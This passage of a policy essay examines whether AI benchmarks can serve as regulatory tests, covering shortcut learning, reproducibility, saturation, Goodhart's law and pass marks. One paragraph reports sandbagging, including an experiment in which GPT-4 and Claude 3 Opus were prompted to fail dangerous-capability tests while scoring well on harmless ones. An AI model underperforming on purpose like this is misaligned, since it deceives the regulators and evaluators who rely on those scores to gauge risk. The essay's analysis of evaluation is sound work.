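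One example is a program that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the program had learned to detect the tube. Its performance fell by more than 20% without the images that showed a drain. A regulator who relied on the original score could have approved a program that works best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

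The review also describes a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for reproducing the results. A company that fails a legal test will want to dispute the result, and neither side can argue its case properly if nobody can repeat the measurement.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest more than 100 citations as a simple sign that researchers accept a benchmark, though they admit that such indicators can be arbitrary. Eriksson's team considers citation counts an insufficient guide for policy, because a benchmark can become popular just by appearing alongside a popular model. Vanschoren lists TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, among the benchmarks relevant to harmful manipulation. But Eriksson's team cites evidence that scores on TruthfulQA and many other safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general ability, so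 a developer could present a model as safer when it is only more capable.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a further problem when a high score brings more regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage it, since customers would see the low scores too. They also propose using the regulator's result if it is much better than the developer's when the regulator follows the developer's stated method. The reputation argument is fairly convincing for general benchmarks, which companies advertise, but less so for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score doesn't drive customers away. In one experiment that Eriksson's team cites, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones.

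The proposed basket has also aged quickly. Its full version includes 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since abandoned. The proposal counts a benchmark as saturated when the best three models are within one percentage point of the maximum. GPQA Diamond, at 94%, would not yet count as saturated unless the regulator lowered the maximum to allow for faulty questions. Saturation matters because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by the most advanced models, so the reference has to rise as they improve. If GPT-4o remained the reference, saturation would matter little, because a benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still separate them from much weaker ones.

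*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that regulators who depend on benchmark scores must also examine whether the benchmarks are valid. Some benchmark designers acknowledge limits on the regulatory use of their work. COMPL-AI, an independent project by ETH Zurich and two partners, translates the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and links 12 of them to public benchmarks. According to *VERA* (2026), COMPL-AI's creators state that it is not official software for auditing legal compliance.

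### Changing tests and stable rules

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, go further than Eriksson's team. They argue that Goodhart's law applies to every measure, so better benchmarks only delay the problem. They propose using several measures at once, giving each major test an expiry date, and having independent reviewers check regularly whether the tests still measure what they are supposed to.

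Their claim is strongest for fixed, public tests that stand in for something else, and weaker when the measure is nearly the same as the goal. If a regulator always tests cancer detectors on new patients, a maker can only optimise for the test by getting better at finding cancer in new patients. ImageNet's rankings also held up after years of reuse.

Their proposals must still let a company know what it has to achieve before it spends years on a product. Using several measures can reveal trade-offs that a single score hides. For hiring software, for example, Gasser and colleagues would separately check accuracy, equal selection rates between groups and stability across different sets of applicants. But the regulator still has to turn the results into one decision. If a good product has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Averaging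 the results avoids this problem, but a high score on one measure can then hide a failure on another. A better compromise seems to be a few measures, each with its own minimum and enough cases to estimate it precisely.

An expiry date on a test is easy to accept when repeating the test costs $1,000, but much harder when repeating it requires another clinical trial. A test that expired halfway through a trial could waste the patients' time and the maker's money. The regulator could let each maker finish under the version in force when its trial began, and apply the new version to later trials. It would also need the power to recheck products already on sale if reviewers found that the old test was seriously misleading.

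If a regulator replaces the test cases to keep a test fresh but leaves the pass mark unchanged, a product that would have passed on the old cases may fail on the new ones. In the ImageNet replication, the classifier ResNet-152 scored 78% on the old pictures and 67% on the new ones, so with a pass mark of 75% it would have passed only on the old set. A regulator can reduce this problem by running a few reference products on both sets and adjusting the pass mark for any difference in difficulty.

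The FDA's change control plans fix the tests and acceptance criteria in advance. Gasser and colleagues cite the plans as an example of oversight that revises itself, but they instead show that a fixed rule can accommodate a changing product.

Reviewing the tests themselves is the most useful of the three proposals, and it need not make the rules unpredictable. Before NASA launched the Hubble telescope, its contractor checked the main mirror with a wrongly calibrated instrument, and nobody made an effective independent check. The mirror's shape was off by about two microns, so the first images were blurred. Reviewers could look for a similar fault in an AI test by comparing its results with those of a second test and with what happens in use. If the results diverged, the regulator could announce a new rule with a transition period and judge products by the existing rule until that period ended.

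EU law also limits how much testing a regulator may demand. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work with the AI Office on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the work, explains in *Science Policy Forum Paper* that the burden includes computing, development effort and disruption to a model's release. A test must also be suitable, so even a benchmark that imposes very little burden is hard to justify if its scores provide little information about risk.

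### What a regulator would need from a benchmark

Eriksson and colleagues want a standard way to judge which benchmarks deserve trust, though they do not think that every regulator must use the same ones. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises their conditions, which include good documentation, clearly defined tasks and metrics, attention to different cultures, protection against gaming, and analysis of errors as well as successes. Meeting these conditions would improve any benchmark, but a decision about a particular product also requires an acceptance threshold and someone accountable for the result.

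To turn the cancer leaderboard into a regulatory test, its organisers would have to do at least the following:

1. State which patients the detectors are for, and whether a detector will replace a radiologist or assist one.
2. Draw scans from that group of patients, with enough cancers for a precise estimate of sensitivity.
3. Test each detector exactly as its maker sells it, including the threshold.
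4. Publish the minimums and the rule for uncertainty before anyone sees the results.
5. Have an independent body run the test on scans that the makers have never seen, and let makers challenge reference answers they believe are wrong.
6. Number each version of the test, pay someone to maintain it, and compare its results with the cancers that hospitals later find or miss.

The second condition matters especially for deep learning. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that researchers can choose patients for a drug trial by weight because pharmacology explains why weight affects the dose. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a scan will cause a detector to make errors, so organisers need a random sample of scans instead of a few typical ones chosen by judgement.

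The metric must also mean something outside the test. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that engineers' tools for analysing risk work only with quantities whose scales have known properties. A health service can multiply a miss rate of 9% by the 500 cancers it expects in a year and plan for about 45 missed cases. It could not use the basket score of 0.99 in this way, as that score is useful only for comparing the model with others.

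A basket of benchmarks used only to select models for closer examination could meet looser conditions, because further tests can correct a false alarm. It would still need a way to catch models that wrongly score too low, such as occasional full evaluations of models just below the threshold.

NIST's AITE programme uses hidden data and measures uncertainty, both of which a regulator needs, but it sets no pass mark. A health regulator that wanted to use the programme's human genome test would first have to establish how closely the 10,000 trials resemble the work of the laboratories it oversees, and then decide how many false alarms and missed errors those laboratories can tolerate.
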